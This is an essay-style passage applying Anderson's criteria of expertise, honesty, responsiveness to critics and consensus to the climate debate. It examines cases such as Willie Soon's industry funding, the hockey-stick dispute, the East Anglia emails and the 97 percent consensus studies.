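Willie Soon, a researcher at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, argued that changes in the sun explain much of the recent warming. The centre paid him no salary, so he lived on grants. According to Inside Climate News' *Documents Reveal Fossil Fuel Fingerprints on Contrarian Climate Research*, Southern Company, an electricity company that burns a lot of coal, gave $409,754 for his work between 2006 and 2015. ExxonMobil, the American Petroleum Institute and the Charles Koch Foundation together gave nearly $800,000 more.

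Soon described his papers as "deliverables" produced in return for this money. His centre's agreement with Southern let the company comment on drafts and barred the centre from naming it as a funder without permission. DeSmog's *How Often Were Willie Soon's Industry-Funded "Deliverables" Referenced by the IPCC?* reports a New York Times count of at least 11 papers published since 2008 without disclosure of industry funding. In a 2015 paper, Soon and his three co-authors declared no conflicts of interest.

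A spokeswoman for the centre replied that funders had no influence on the research and that other scientists had reviewed it. In a statement that the Heartland Institute released in March 2015, Soon called the reports an attempt to silence him and said he had followed what he understood to be normal disclosure practice in his field. He said he would disclose more if journals asked the same of authors on all sides.

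His call for equal treatment is reasonable, and his employer had signed the secrecy clause. Neither point explains why he declared no conflicts of interest when he could have declined to name a funder. Still, the money does not show that he wrote anything he didn't believe. A coal-burning company can find a scientist who already blames the sun for global warming and pay him to publish more. Each paper may then be sincere, but the public sees more such papers than it would have without the company's money.

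After governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol, the American Petroleum Institute drew up a plan to spend millions of dollars persuading the public that the treaty rested on shaky science. Robert Gehri, Soon's contact at Southern, was one of the 12 people on the planning team. The New York Times exposed the plan almost immediately, in April 1998, but the details of Soon's funding took much longer to come out. Greenpeace's *Dr. Willie Soon* dates one release of records about Southern's payments to February 2013 and the release of the contracts to February 2015, nine years after the payments began.

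Greenpeace and another campaign group obtained the papers through freedom of information requests, which few laypeople would think of making. Such requests apply only to public bodies, so they would not have worked on a private think tank.

### The imitation journal article

The Oregon Petition's 1998 mailing is an easier case. The article enclosed with it, which Soon co-wrote, looked like a paper from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, but the journal had not peer-reviewed or published it. Anderson notes that it had a fake volume number, page numbers and publication date. Robinson, the petition's organiser, said that he had copied the format because scientists like reading it, and that he had not meant to fool anyone. His reason might explain the columns and typeface, but not the invented volume number.

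Anyone could have checked the journal's list of contents for the article. The academy disowned the petition in April 1998, within months of the mailing, but people who signed it the day it arrived did not have that warning. The imitation also undermined the credentials check, because it made an unreviewed article look as if experts had approved it.

### Whether mainstream scientists are biased too

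Contrarians agree that money can corrupt research and say that it has corrupted the mainstream. Levy, citing the philosopher Alexander Guerrero, thinks it is not unreasonable to suppose that incentives play similar roles on both sides. Many scientists depend on "soft money", meaning they need new grants to keep being paid, and they also want prestige.

Levy also cites the replication crisis, in which many published results did not hold up when researchers repeated the studies. He blames it partly on scientists choosing methods that helped them publish rather than find the truth. These problems aren't limited to one side, and Soon himself depended on grants for his salary.

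The usual reply is that a scientist who disproved human-caused warming would become famous, so ambition should produce dissent. Levy agrees that the rewards would be enormous but doubts that a dissenter could easily earn them. No single experiment could overturn so broad a theory. Gathering strong evidence against it, if there were any, would probably take years and the help of many other laboratories, and a dissenter would struggle to get grants or collaborators. Levy argues that a novice who does not know whom to trust therefore cannot settle the matter by comparing the two sides' incentives. He does not claim that climate scientists are as compromised as the Heartland Institute.

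This argument answers the usual reply well, because it explains how a false consensus could survive despite the reward for overturning it. It is less convincing about smaller challenges, such as publishing evidence that one effect is weaker than others think. Christy's career shows that someone can do such work while holding a university post and helping to write IPCC reports.

The findings of ExxonMobil's scientists are better evidence than the imagined prize. Their employer stood to gain if carbon dioxide turned out to be harmless, and it could afford research without government grants. Yet their papers and projections agreed with the mainstream. A layperson can see why this matters without knowing any climate science, just as a juror notices when testimony hurts the witness's own side.

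The evidence is limited because it comes from one company, whose scientists often worked with academics and presumably wanted their respect. It is strong evidence against the idea that government grants produced the finding, but weaker evidence against the idea that scientists conform to one another.

A layperson can also compare the terms on which scientists receive money. A public grant with a named funder differs from a contract that lets a company comment on drafts and keep its name out of print. Contrarians say that governments fund climate research because they expect bad news. This may affect which questions scientists study, but it doesn't remove the difference in terms.

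### The East Anglia emails

In November 2009, shortly before a United Nations climate summit in Copenhagen, someone posted online more than 1,000 emails stolen from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. Critics alleged that the unit's scientists had manipulated the temperature record, withheld data and kept opponents out of journals. The most quoted message was a 1999 email in which Phil Jones, the unit's director, mentioned using a "trick" to "hide the decline".

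The decline Jones referred to was in temperatures that scientists had estimated from certain tree rings, but many readers thought he was hiding a fall in world temperatures. The tree-ring estimates stopped matching thermometer readings after about 1960. In a graph for the World Meteorological Organization, Jones replaced the unreliable end of the tree-ring data with thermometer readings. He used "trick" to mean a neat way of doing something. Scientists had already discussed the mismatch in journals.

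Three British inquiries reported in 2010. A House of Commons committee cleared Jones of trying to mislead people with the phrases in the 1999 email. A panel led by the geologist Lord Oxburgh found no deliberate malpractice in the unit's research. The longest inquiry, led by the former civil servant Sir Muir Russell, concluded that the scientists' rigour and honesty were not in doubt. His team downloaded public weather-station data and produced its own temperature trend within two days. This showed that the unit could not have kept critics from checking its results.

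The Russell review also criticised the unit and the university for a consistent lack of openness, especially in handling requests for information. It called the 1999 graph misleading because nothing on it explained that Jones had cut off one set of data and joined on another.

Contrarians called the inquiries a whitewash. The Global Warming Policy Foundation, a British think tank critical of climate policy, published a report by the blogger Andrew Montford arguing that the inquiries were neither independent nor thorough. The university had set up two of the three, and Oxburgh had business interests in low-carbon energy. A layperson who applies Anderson's first check to Soon should apply it to Oxburgh too. The Russell team's calculation is more persuasive than any of the verdicts because other people can repeat it.

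The honesty check partly worked, because there was a misleading graph and there was secrecy. It failed when people concluded from a few phrases that scientists had invented the warming. The timing made this mistake hard to avoid. Anderson ran her web searches in April 2010, and the Russell review did not appear until July, so a citizen making the same searches in April would have found serious accusations and only some of the answers. Her decision rule, which is to accept a consensus even if a few of its members have been dishonest, offers some protection against this mistake.

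### A false picture of science

The philosopher Stephen John offers an explanation for errors of this kind. As Levy summarises it, laypeople tend to think that scientists should rarely or never defer to one another, and this mistaken picture of science leads them to take routine, justified practice for fraud or corruption. If John is right, Anderson's honesty check requires more knowledge than she allows for, because laypeople have to know how researchers normally talk and work before they can judge whether an email is incriminating.

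In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, John uses climate science to argue that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent with the public. He cares about whether people end up with true beliefs, and he thinks that showing them how scientists reach their findings can make that less likely. He compares openness about research to publicity about the inside of a sausage factory, which does not necessarily sell sausages.

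Moore (2018) replies that experts' distrust of laypeople is at least as important a problem as laypeople's distrust of experts. His example is a survey published in 1961, in which 90 percent of doctors said they would choose not to tell patients they had cancer. Some of the doctors feared, without evidence, that patients would kill themselves. In *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, Figdor (2023) argues that John's case looks weak once journalists are taken into account, since they are a key part of how science reaches the public.

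The East Anglia case supports John's diagnosis better than his conclusion. People did misread ordinary talk among scientists, but they took it as an admission of wrongdoing partly because it was private and the unit had resisted requests for information. Scientists who conceal things also remove the evidence that Anderson's check depends on, so laypeople can't tell them from people who are hiding something worse.

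The paper *lying increases trust in science* accepts that openness about bad news lowers trust, but attributes this to the public's belief that science is infallible. It recommends correcting that belief through education. This would also make the honesty check more reliable, but people would need to learn something about how scientists work before judging whether scientists are honest.

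## Checking whether experts answer their critics

After expertise and honesty, the layperson assesses epistemic responsibility, which concerns how people treat their critics. Anderson lists four signs that someone is avoiding accountability to other researchers:

- evading peer review: refusing without good reason to share data or explain methods, not submitting work to peer-reviewed journals, or taking it to the press and politicians before other experts have seen it;
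- dialogic irrationality: repeating a claim after others have publicly refuted it, without responding to the refutation;
- promoting crackpot theories in other fields, such as the theory that HIV does not cause AIDS;
- choosing to associate with crackpots, for example by publishing in their venues.

The two signs about crackpots apply to few people, because Anderson counts a theory as crackpot only if the general public knows it has no foundation. Homeopathy doesn't qualify, since many laypeople take it seriously. Laypeople can also learn little from these signs about how a person has handled objections to their climate work.

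Dialogic irrationality is more useful because a layperson can sometimes spot it without understanding the subject. In Anderson's imaginary argument about evolution, a denier claims that there are no transitional fossils between species. A paleontologist answers with a line of whale ancestors, starting with the four-legged *Sinonyx*, in which the hind legs gradually disappear and the nostrils move to the top of the head to become a blowhole. The denier then repeats the claim. A layperson who has never heard of *Sinonyx* can tell that the denier hasn't addressed the whale example.

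Anderson doesn't expect scientists to answer every alternative theory, since they may never hear of some. She applies the test only where a layperson can verify that the two sides have engaged with each other.

### The hockey-stick dispute

Anderson's main climate example is the "hockey stick", a graph of Northern Hemisphere temperatures over the past thousand years. The line is fairly flat for centuries and then rises steeply in the twentieth century. Reliable thermometer records go back only about 150 years, so scientists estimate earlier temperatures from proxies such as tree rings, corals and ice cores. Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes combined many proxies in a 1998 paper covering 600 years and a 1999 paper covering 1,000. They concluded that the hemisphere was warmer in the late twentieth century than at any other time in the millennium. The IPCC featured the graph prominently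 in its 2001 report.

The best-known critics were Stephen McIntyre, who had worked in mining, and Ross McKitrick, an economist at the University of Guelph. They published their first critique in 2003. Their most influential paper, *Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance* (2005), appeared in *Geophysical Research Letters*, a mainstream peer-reviewed journal. It concerned principal components analysis, which replaces many data series with a few composite ones that keep as much of the variation as possible.

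Researchers normally measure each series against its average over its whole length. Mann and his colleagues measured their tree-ring series against the average of the modern period alone, which exaggerates the variation in any series whose modern values differ from its earlier ones. If a series stands at 0 for 500 years and at 1 for the last 100, its squared deviations add up to about 83 when measured from the full average, but to 500 when measured from the last century's average. The series seems to vary six times as much, so the analysis gives it more weight. McIntyre and McKitrick ran the method on random series with no climate signal, in which each value tended to resemble the one before. The first composite it produced was nearly always shaped like a hockey stick.

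Mann had already replied on RealClimate, a blog written by climate scientists. In *On Yet Another False Claim by McIntyre and McKitrick* (2005), he rejected the idea that the choice of average had created the shape of his graph. Peter Huybers, of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, took a position between Mann and his critics. In *Comment on "Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance"* (2005), he reproduced the critics' statistical results and agreed that the method tended to enhance twentieth-century trends. He also raised other questions, including how to scale the tree-ring data before combining them. The journal accepted a reply from McIntyre and McKitrick along with his comment.

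Supporters of the critics often claimed more than the paper did. The blog post *Climate change* (Pannell Discussions, 2005) said that correcting the errors made the hockey stick vanish and twentieth-century temperatures look unremarkable. McIntyre himself complained in *Reply to Huybers #1* (Climate Audit, 2005) about "disinformation" that credited him and McKitrick with their own temperature reconstruction.

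The blog post also accused Mann and his colleagues of refusing to release their full data and computer code. If that was true, mainstream scientists had shown Anderson's first sign of irresponsibility. Mann made his code public later in 2005, after Congressman Joe Barton had opened an investigation into the three researchers. According to Encyclopedia.pub, Sherwood Boehlert, the chairman of the House Science Committee, called that investigation "misguided and illegitimate".

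Boehlert asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the science. The National Research Council's *Surface Temperature Reconstructions for the Last 2,000 Years* (2006) gave different levels of confidence to different claims:

- it had high confidence that the last few decades of the twentieth century were warmer worldwide than any comparable period in the previous 400 years;
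- it found it plausible that they were the warmest such period in the Northern Hemisphere for 1,000 years;
- it had even less confidence in the 1999 paper's claims that the 1990s were likely the warmest decade of the millennium and 1998 the warmest year;
- it had very little confidence in any statement about average temperatures before about the year 900.

The committee added that such reconstructions are not the primary evidence for human-caused warming.

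The National Academy of Sciences' report also confirmed the critics' main statistical point. The committee generated sets of 50 random series, each with 600 values, and found that measuring them against their last 100 values produced a false trend in the first composite. But it warned that comparing single composites can be misleading because a reconstruction uses several together.

The committee's statistics supported the critics on a further point. Researchers test a reconstruction against thermometer readings they have set aside. To calculate one measure, the coefficient of efficiency, they divide the reconstruction's mean squared error by the mean squared error from guessing the average of the test period, then subtract the result from 1. A score of zero means the reconstruction does no better than the guess. When two other researchers repeated the 1999 procedure, their scores ranged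 from 0.103 down to −0.215, depending on how far back they went. The committee noted that a reconstruction with a low score may still give a useful range of temperatures.

Anderson writes that the review found errors but confirmed "the substance of the results". This is fair for the last 400 years but too strong for the full millennium. She also says that one of the original researchers then corrected the errors, but the paper she cites is from 2004, two years before the review. A better example of a response to the review is Mann, Zhang and colleagues (2008), *Proxy-based reconstructions of hemispheric and global surface temperature variations*, which followed its suggestions. It used many more proxies, and the team had tested its methods on simulated climates. It found recent warmth unusual for at least 1,300 years, with or without tree-ring data. In 2021 the IPCC concluded with high confidence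 that the world had warmed faster since 1970 than in any other 50-year period of at least the last 2,000 years.

The critics say they showed the original method was unsound, and Mann's side says the original conclusion has held up. Both can be right, because later work with better methods can support a conclusion first reached with a flawed method.

| Step | What a layperson could follow | What needed training |
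|---|---|---|
| Papers of 1998 and 1999 | The graph and its conclusion | How the team combined the proxies |
| McIntyre and McKitrick's 2005 paper | That a mainstream journal published it | Whether the flaw changed the final graph |
| Argument over code | Whether the code was public | Whether others could repeat the work without it |
| Huybers's comment and the reply | That he accepted part of the criticism, and that the critics answered him | Who was right about scaling |
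| Review of 2006 | How confident the committee was in each claim | The test scores |
| Reconstruction of 2008 | That Mann's team cited the review and used new data | Whether the new methods solved the problem |

The review was the easiest step to follow because the National Research Council's press release, *'High Confidence' That Planet Is Warmest in 400 Years* (2006), gave the main findings in plain language. But a layperson searching in 2006 would also have found that three statisticians, in a report Barton requested, backed McIntyre and McKitrick. Their report dealt mainly with the original method, so it did not settle whether the later evidence supported the same conclusion.

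Anderson says that contrarians went on alleging fraud "as if nothing has happened since". Her evidence is the Senate minority staff's list of dissenters, which she describes as an archive where accusations are added and never removed. Her criticism may be fair to that list, but McIntyre and McKitrick did answer a critic in 2005, when they replied to Huybers in the journal where he had challenged them.

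### Contrarians who publish in journals

Anderson also states that contrarians "don't publish their criticisms in peer-reviewed scientific journals". The 2005 paper alone shows that this is false as a general rule. Her own evidence doesn't support it either. She cites a Wikipedia list of dissenting scientists, according to which most had not published their dissent in peer-reviewed journals. This implies that a minority had.

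Some contrarians also reply to objections in journals. Christopher Monckton, a British peer, published a simple climate model in *Science Bulletin* in 2015 with Willie Soon and two others. Another group objected that Monckton's team had not validated the model against observations. *Keeping it simple* (Monckton of Brenchley, Soon and colleagues, 2015) answered the objection in 13 pages in the same journal. A layperson could not accuse the team of ignoring the objection, whatever the quality of the answer.

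The peer-review check is therefore a matter of degree. A layperson can ask how much of someone's case has appeared in journals and whether that person has replied to published criticism. Someone who once published a narrow technical paper but makes broader claims only on television has submitted little of their case to other experts.

Publication is also a weak guarantee of quality. Several editors of the journal *Climate Research* resigned after it published a 2003 paper by Soon and the astronomer Sallie Baliunas, and the editor of *Remote Sensing* resigned in 2011 over a paper by two other contrarians. Benestad, Hygen and colleagues (2013), in *Agnotology*, cite both cases as failures of peer review and note that neither journal retracted the paper. A layperson can easily understand that an editor resigned, but may not know whether the paper was bad or colleagues pressured the editor to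 leave.

### What went wrong in 38 contrarian papers

Rasmus Benestad, a Norwegian climate scientist, led a team that tried to find out why some published papers reach contrarian conclusions. In *Let's learn from mistakes* (2015), he explains that the team chose 38 of the most visible contrarian papers instead of a random sample. They started by assuming each paper was valid, then tried to disprove this by repeating the work. They put their code online so others could check it.

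In one of the papers, Ole Humlum and two colleagues fitted three cycles to the last 4,000 years of temperatures from a Greenland ice core and used them to forecast the climate. The cycles lasted 2,804, 1,186 and 556 years. With enough cycles, a researcher can match almost any stretch of data, so a good fit doesn't show that the cycles are real. Humlum's group had left out the older data in the same file, explaining that they were mainly interested in the recent past and its use for forecasting. When Benestad's team extended the cycles back another 6,000 years, the cycles no longer matched the temperatures.

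Dana Nuccitelli, a co-author, writes in *Here's what happens when you try to replicate climate contrarian papers* that the most common problem was leaving out inconvenient data. Other problems were curve-fitting of the kind Humlum used and implausible physics, such as attributing global warming to the orbits of Jupiter and Saturn. ScienceAlert also lists false dichotomies and unsuitable statistics. Nuccitelli adds that the papers share no alternative explanation, since some attribute warming to the sun, some to the planets and others to the oceans.

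The study did not check a matched set of mainstream papers, so the team could not measure how much the two groups differed. Nuccitelli accepts that replicating mainstream papers would uncover some errors too, but says that such flaws were the norm among the contrarian ones. Benestad's reason for leaving out mainstream papers was that errors are more likely among outliers, which is plausible but is part of what a critic would dispute. The economist Richard Tol, who refereed an earlier version, commented that 38 papers were too many to replicate and too few to reveal patterns. The study is good evidence of how particular papers failed, but much weaker evidence about contrarian research as a whole.

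Five journals rejected the study before *Theoretical and Applied Climatology* published it in 2015. One referee was McKitrick, whose own work was among the 38 papers, and Benestad accused him of acting as a gatekeeper. McKitrick replied that the editors knew of his involvement and had asked him for that reason, and that he could not have vetoed a paper that several journals turned down. Two readers who disagreed with McKitrick's position agreed that editors often consult the person being criticized. According to RealClimate's *Anti-scientists* (2016), McKitrick later wrote to the journal to object to the study.

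This history complicates a test that Anderson suggests in a footnote. Like Schneider, she expects dissenters who complain of suppression to document their rejected papers, and she also wants to see the referees' comments and the dissenters' replies. Benestad published a similar record for a paper that attacked contrarians. Rejections alone don't show bias, and a layperson would need to understand the papers to know which rejections were unfair.

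### Parallel journals and reports

Contrarians can also publish in journals that look like mainstream ones but apply different standards. McIntyre and McKitrick's 2003 critique appeared in *Energy & Environment*, whose editor told a reporter that year that she was to some extent following her own political agenda. In *New research published on MBH98* (2005), they announced a paper in that journal alongside their paper in *Geophysical Research Letters* and described both journals as "well-known science journals". A layperson reading the announcement would have had no reason to treat the two journals differently.

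The journal *Pattern Recognition in Physics* had a mainstream publisher, the German company Copernicus, but closed in 2014 after less than a year. A special issue had linked the planets to changes in the sun and questioned the IPCC's forecast of continued warming. Copernicus complained that the editors had picked referees through personal connections. Until then, the journal would have passed a simple check of whether it was peer reviewed.

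The Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change (NIPCC), whose name closely resembles the IPCC's, does something similar with reports. The Heartland Institute publishes the NIPCC's long surveys of the literature. The NIPCC's organisers argue that scientists without government backing can consider evidence that the IPCC neglects. Benestad and his colleagues say that the NIPCC and Heartland have promoted ideas from some of the papers that Benestad's team re-examined. A survey built on such papers can repeat the papers' mistakes even if it contains hundreds of genuine journal references.

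A layperson can compare how the two panels deal with criticism. The IPCC publishes reviewers' comments on its drafts along with its authors' responses, so anyone can see whether the authors answered a particular objection. It makes sense to look for a similar record behind any rival report, since a reference list shows only what the authors read.

### The skilled debater

In a second version of Anderson's whale example, the denier replies that two of the fossil animals can't be ancestors of whales because they were reptiles. The reply is false, but it addresses the paleontologist's point. Anderson accepts that a layperson could not call this denier dialogically irrational, so anyone who knows enough to invent a relevant reply can pass the check.

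Levy considers this a serious weakness because public arguments about climate change involve many well-prepared speakers. He goes further than Goldman, who warned about well-coached speakers, and expects a prepared debater to outperform a real expert every time unless the expert is also a skilled debater. He also thinks disputes probably persist partly because both sides seem to offer good replies.

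A layperson could follow an exchange for longer. With patience, they might notice someone irresponsibly repeating a claim in speeches after abandoning it in a journal. But each round tends to be more technical than the last, and whoever replied most recently will seem to have answered everything. Publishing delays can also mislead. Humlum's paper appeared in 2011 and Benestad's formal rebuttal in 2015, so for about four years a layperson looking only in journals could have thought the paper had gone largely unanswered.

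The check works best against contrarians who merely repeat themselves. With skilled ones, it can show that there is a real argument but not which side has the better case. McIntyre and McKitrick answered their critics in the hockey-stick dispute, which was good evidence that they deserved a hearing, but not that twentieth-century temperatures were unremarkable.

### Harmful and useful dissent

Some philosophers have asked whether certain dissent does more harm than good, even when it appears in journals. Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner, in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (2015), argued that dissent from a scientific claim damages the pursuit of knowledge when four conditions hold together:

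- wrongly rejecting the claim would probably have severe consequences;
- the dissenting research violates established standards;
- the research is unwilling to accept risks to producers, such as needless regulation, and so leaves the public facing greater risks;
- the two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

They also worried that persistent attacks take up scientists' time and make them afraid to study certain subjects or state their conclusions plainly. They would not condemn a careful paper just because an oil company welcomed it, since their conditions also require that the research break the standards of its field.

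In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann doubt that anyone can reliably separate harmful from useful dissent in this way. Scientists often disagree about which standards apply and whether a study has broken them, so efforts to discourage harmful dissent might silence critics who have found real mistakes. De Melo-Martín and Intemann also argue that blaming dissent distracts from other obstacles to good policy, such as disagreements over values and the public's lack of good reasons to trust scientific institutions.

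The hockey-stick dispute supports their concern about standards. In early 2005, Mann was calling McIntyre and McKitrick's claims false, and a layperson who accepted his word could have concluded that their research broke the standards of the field. The National Academy's committee confirmed their main statistical point the following year. Someone who applied Biddle and Leuschner's conditions correctly would not have condemned the paper, but in 2005 that person would have had to settle the statistical argument first.

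The conditions are easier to use once other researchers have examined the work. Benestad's team showed that Humlum's cycles failed on the older data. Later forecasts that used those cycles without addressing the failure would be hard to defend as useful dissent. Even then, the sensible response is to give the forecasts less weight, which doesn't require stopping anyone from publishing.

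## Checking for a consensus

The last step in Anderson's method is to find out whether the experts who pass the earlier checks agree with one another. She names three kinds of evidence:

- reviews of the peer-reviewed literature, which can show that most work in a field states or takes for granted a common view;
- surveys of experts, provided that the questions are fair, the sample is representative and only trustworthy experts take part;
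- statements and reports by leaders of the field, such as those of the National Academy of Sciences.

In 2010 she found all three through Wikipedia. A review of research papers had found none that rejected human-caused warming, a survey had found 97 percent agreement among active climatologists, and 32 national science academies had endorsed the theory.

Official statements are the easiest of the three for a layperson to read, and the IPCC's have grown firmer over time. In a publisher's press release, Harper (2021) contrasts the cautious 1996 wording, "balance of evidence suggests", with the 2021 description of human influence as "an established fact". But a committee that drafts a statement may play down disagreement among members. Oreskes raised this possibility in 2004 and tested it by reading what scientists had published.

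### The main studies

Oreskes sorted 928 abstracts (summaries of research papers) from 1993 to 2003 into six categories. She counted three of the categories as accepting the IPCC's view that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the recent warming: papers that endorsed the view, papers on the effects of climate change, and papers on ways to limit it. The other papers dealt with methods or ancient climates, and she placed none in the category for rejecting the IPCC's view.

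Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman, of the University of Illinois at Chicago, instead asked scientists directly. They invited 10,257 Earth scientists to complete an online survey designed to take less than two minutes, and about 31 percent did. They reported the results in 2009.

John Cook describes his 2013 study in Monash Lens' *The scientific consensus on climate change gets even stronger*. He extended Oreskes's method with volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts contrarian arguments. Two volunteers rated each abstract without seeing who had written it. At first they disagreed about the paper's position 33 percent of the time. After comparing notes they still disagreed 16 percent of the time, and a third person settled those cases. Cook's team also asked authors to rate their own papers. In 2016 he and the researchers behind several earlier studies published a joint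 summary of their results.

Lynas and two co-authors (2021) reviewed papers published since 2012. *Consensus revisited* (Myers, Doran and colleagues, 2021) surveyed Earth scientists again, ten years after Doran's first survey.

| Study | Question | Sample | Denominator of the main figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oreskes, 2004 | Does the paper accept that greenhouse gases caused most of the recent warming? | 928 abstracts | All 928 | 75% accepted it, openly or by implication; none rejected it |
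| Doran and Zimmerman, 2009 | Is human activity a "significant contributing factor" in changing temperatures? | 3,146 Earth scientists | 77 climate specialists | 97.4% said yes |
| Cook's team, 2013 | Does the abstract say or imply that humans are causing warming? | 11,944 abstracts | 4,014 with a stated or implied position | 97.1% endorsed it |
| The same, rated by authors | Does the whole paper say or imply it? | 2,142 papers | 1,381 with a position | 97.2% endorsed it |
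| Cook and others, 2016 | Are humans causing recent warming? | Earlier studies | Publishing climate scientists, as each study defined them | 90–100% agreed |
| Lynas, 2021 | Does the abstract reject human-caused warming? | 3,000 abstracts, drawn from 88,125 papers | All papers, including those with no position | Over 99% did not; four did |
| Myers and colleagues, 2021 | Is the Earth warming mostly because of human activity? | Earth scientists, surveyed in 2019 | 153 confirmed climate experts | 98.7% said yes |

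These percentages do not form a trend, because the researchers counted papers differently. In the 2021 review, Lynas and his co-authors counted every paper that did not reject human-caused warming as agreeing, while Cook's team had left out papers that took no position. By the newer method, Cook's result would have been 99.3 percent, since 78 of his 11,944 abstracts rejected the consensus. Hoptown Chronicle's *Meteorologists and economic geologists join other earth scientists in believing humans cause* nevertheless presents the 2021 review as an update that raised agreement from 97 percent to more than 99.9 percent. Rejections do seem to have become rarer, falling from about one paper in 150 to one in 750, though the second figure rests on four papers.

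### Papers that take no position

Contrarians often point out that 66.4 percent of the abstracts in Cook's study took no position on the cause of warming and only 32.6 percent endorsed the consensus. They argue that the 97 percent figure is misleading because it leaves out most of the abstracts.

Cook's team replied that scientists seldom restate what their readers already accept. Scientists' ratings of their own papers give this reply some support. Among papers whose abstracts took no position, they rated 53.8 percent as endorsing human-caused warming somewhere in the full text. However, only 14 percent of the scientists whom the team contacted responded. Those who did also rated 39 papers as rejecting the consensus, while the volunteers had found 12. Rejections made up 2.8 percent of the papers with a position by the scientists' ratings and 1.5 percent by the volunteers'.

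The share of papers counted as endorsing the consensus depends heavily on how a survey treats papers that state no position. When Cook's team applied its stricter rules to 894 of the papers from Oreskes's search and period, it classed 28 percent as endorsing the consensus, compared with her 75 percent. She had assumed that someone who studies the effects of climate change accepts its cause, though she admitted that some of these researchers might privately think the change is natural. Neither count found any rejections, and that result does not depend on how one interprets the papers that state no position.

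One critic, the social anthropologist Benny Peiser, searched the same database and said that several abstracts rejected or doubted the human cause. According to Skeptical Science, he withdrew the criticism after others examined the papers. Another critic, Schulte, later reviewed 539 abstracts from 2004 to early 2007 and counted 6 percent as rejections, including six explicit ones. Cook's team found no explicit rejections in almost the same period. It suggested that Schulte's percentages of both endorsements and rejections were higher because the team's stricter rules had put more abstracts in the group with no position.

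A layperson has reason to be careful with any of these counts, because the raters had opinions of their own. Cook's volunteers accepted the consensus, and he hoped to influence the public. Scientific American's *How to Determine the Scientific Consensus on Global Warming* reports his view that people will want action once they know scientists agree. His team acknowledged the risk of bias and reduced it by hiding the authors' names from the volunteers. Authors' ratings of their own papers are a better protection against bias, and they gave nearly the same percentage, although authors who cared about the result may have been more likely to reply.

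### Small groups of specialists

Critics of Doran and Zimmerman's survey object that 3,146 people took part but the famous 97 percent describes only 77 of them. Those 77 named climate science as their field, had published more than half of their recent peer-reviewed papers on climate change, and answered the question about human activity, to which 75 said yes.

Doran and Zimmerman (2009), in *Reply to Comments on "Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change"*, answered critics in the journal that had published the survey. Their original report had already explained that the group of specialists was small because they wanted to see how opinion varied with expertise, and it gave figures for less specialised groups too. Of all respondents, 82 percent said yes, but only 64 percent of meteorologists and 47 percent of economic geologists did. A layperson who follows Anderson's ranking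 should give the specialists more weight, because a palaeontologist's opinion on the causes of present warming is worth little more than a chemist's.

Such a small group makes the number less precise. If the 77 were a random sample of such specialists, the true level of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 91 to 99 percent. But they were not quite a random sample, since nearly 70 percent of the scientists invited did not reply, and 90 percent of those who did worked at American institutions.

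Myers and colleagues partly solved this problem by checking independently who the climate experts were, instead of relying on self-descriptions. Of the 153 experts they confirmed, all but two said that the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity. Among experts with at least 20 climate papers between 2015 and 2019, agreement was 100 percent. SciTechDaily's *How has scientific agreement on the anthropogenic nature of climate change evolved* reports that agreement among meteorologists had reached 91 percent. The earlier figure of 64 percent came from just 36 meteorologists, but the rise is too large to be due to chance alone.

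Anderson's rule requires a consensus among trustworthy experts, but these researchers measured agreement among experts without screening them for honesty or for how they treat critics. Agreement is so high here that excluding a few dishonest people from either side would hardly change the result, though it might if the field were split 60 to 40.

### What the experts agree on

Someone who believes that people caused a third of recent warming and natural cycles caused the rest could truthfully tell Doran and Zimmerman that human activity is a significant factor. The same person could sign the Oregon Petition, since signing it means denying only that greenhouse gases will cause catastrophic heating. That person would then count towards both the survey's 97 percent and the petition's 31,000 signatures.

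*Oreskes, 2004* (2020), a post on a contrarian blog, criticizes Oreskes for not separating papers that assumed some human influence, however small, from papers that blamed people for most of the warming. The criticism also applies to Cook's study. His team described the consensus as the view that humans are very likely causing most of the current warming, but they could count an abstract as an endorsement even if it didn't say how much of the warming people caused. One of their examples of an implied endorsement says only that storing carbon in soil is important for limiting climate change.

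Myers and colleagues asked whether global warming is mostly caused by people, so their survey is the best evidence in the table that experts accept that people are the main cause. The survey supports the first three parts of Anderson's climate claim, which concern the warming so far and its human cause.

The fourth part is about the future, and none of the studies in the table measured it. If greenhouse gases caused most of the past warming, more of them will presumably cause more warming. But a layperson can't infer from this how fast the seas will rise, whether storms will become more frequent, or how much damage any of this will do. Someone who cites the 97 percent to support a hurricane forecast is using a figure that doesn't measure agreement about such forecasts.

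To judge how severe the effects of climate change will be, laypeople depend mainly on Anderson's third kind of evidence. The IPCC gives a level of confidence for each of its main findings, so readers can see which effects it is surer of. A contrarian who accepts that humans are causing climate change but disputes a particular forecast of harm may be disagreeing with a much less settled view, so the layperson has to look up the IPCC's confidence in that forecast instead of relying on the general consensus.

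### When agreement counts as evidence

Large numbers impress people, but Goldman argues that a second expert's agreement is sometimes worth nothing. He calls the claim in question H and the two experts X and Y. Once a novice knows that X believes H, Y's belief adds support only if

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) > P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

Y must be more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. A disciple who repeats everything his guru believes fails this condition, because he would agree either way. So does someone who follows X 80 percent of the time, if that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

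Suppose X accepts 90 percent of true claims like H and 30 percent of false ones. X's acceptance of H then triples the odds that H is true, so a novice who started at even odds should be 75 percent confident. How much Y's agreement adds to that confidence depends on how Y reached the same view.

| How Y reaches a view | Chance of agreeing with X if H is true | Chance if H is false | Novice's confidence after hearing both |
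|---|---|---|---|
| Copies X | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Copies X four times out of five | 80% | 80% | 75% |
| Examines X's reasons critically | 95% | 70% | 80% |
| Does a separate experiment, as reliable as X's work | 90% | 30% | 90% |

Goldman accepts that Y's agreement with X still adds some evidence if Y has heard X's reasons, looked for weaknesses that X missed and found none. He thinks a novice may reasonably presume that scientists have this partial independence, since they can be expected to criticise one another.

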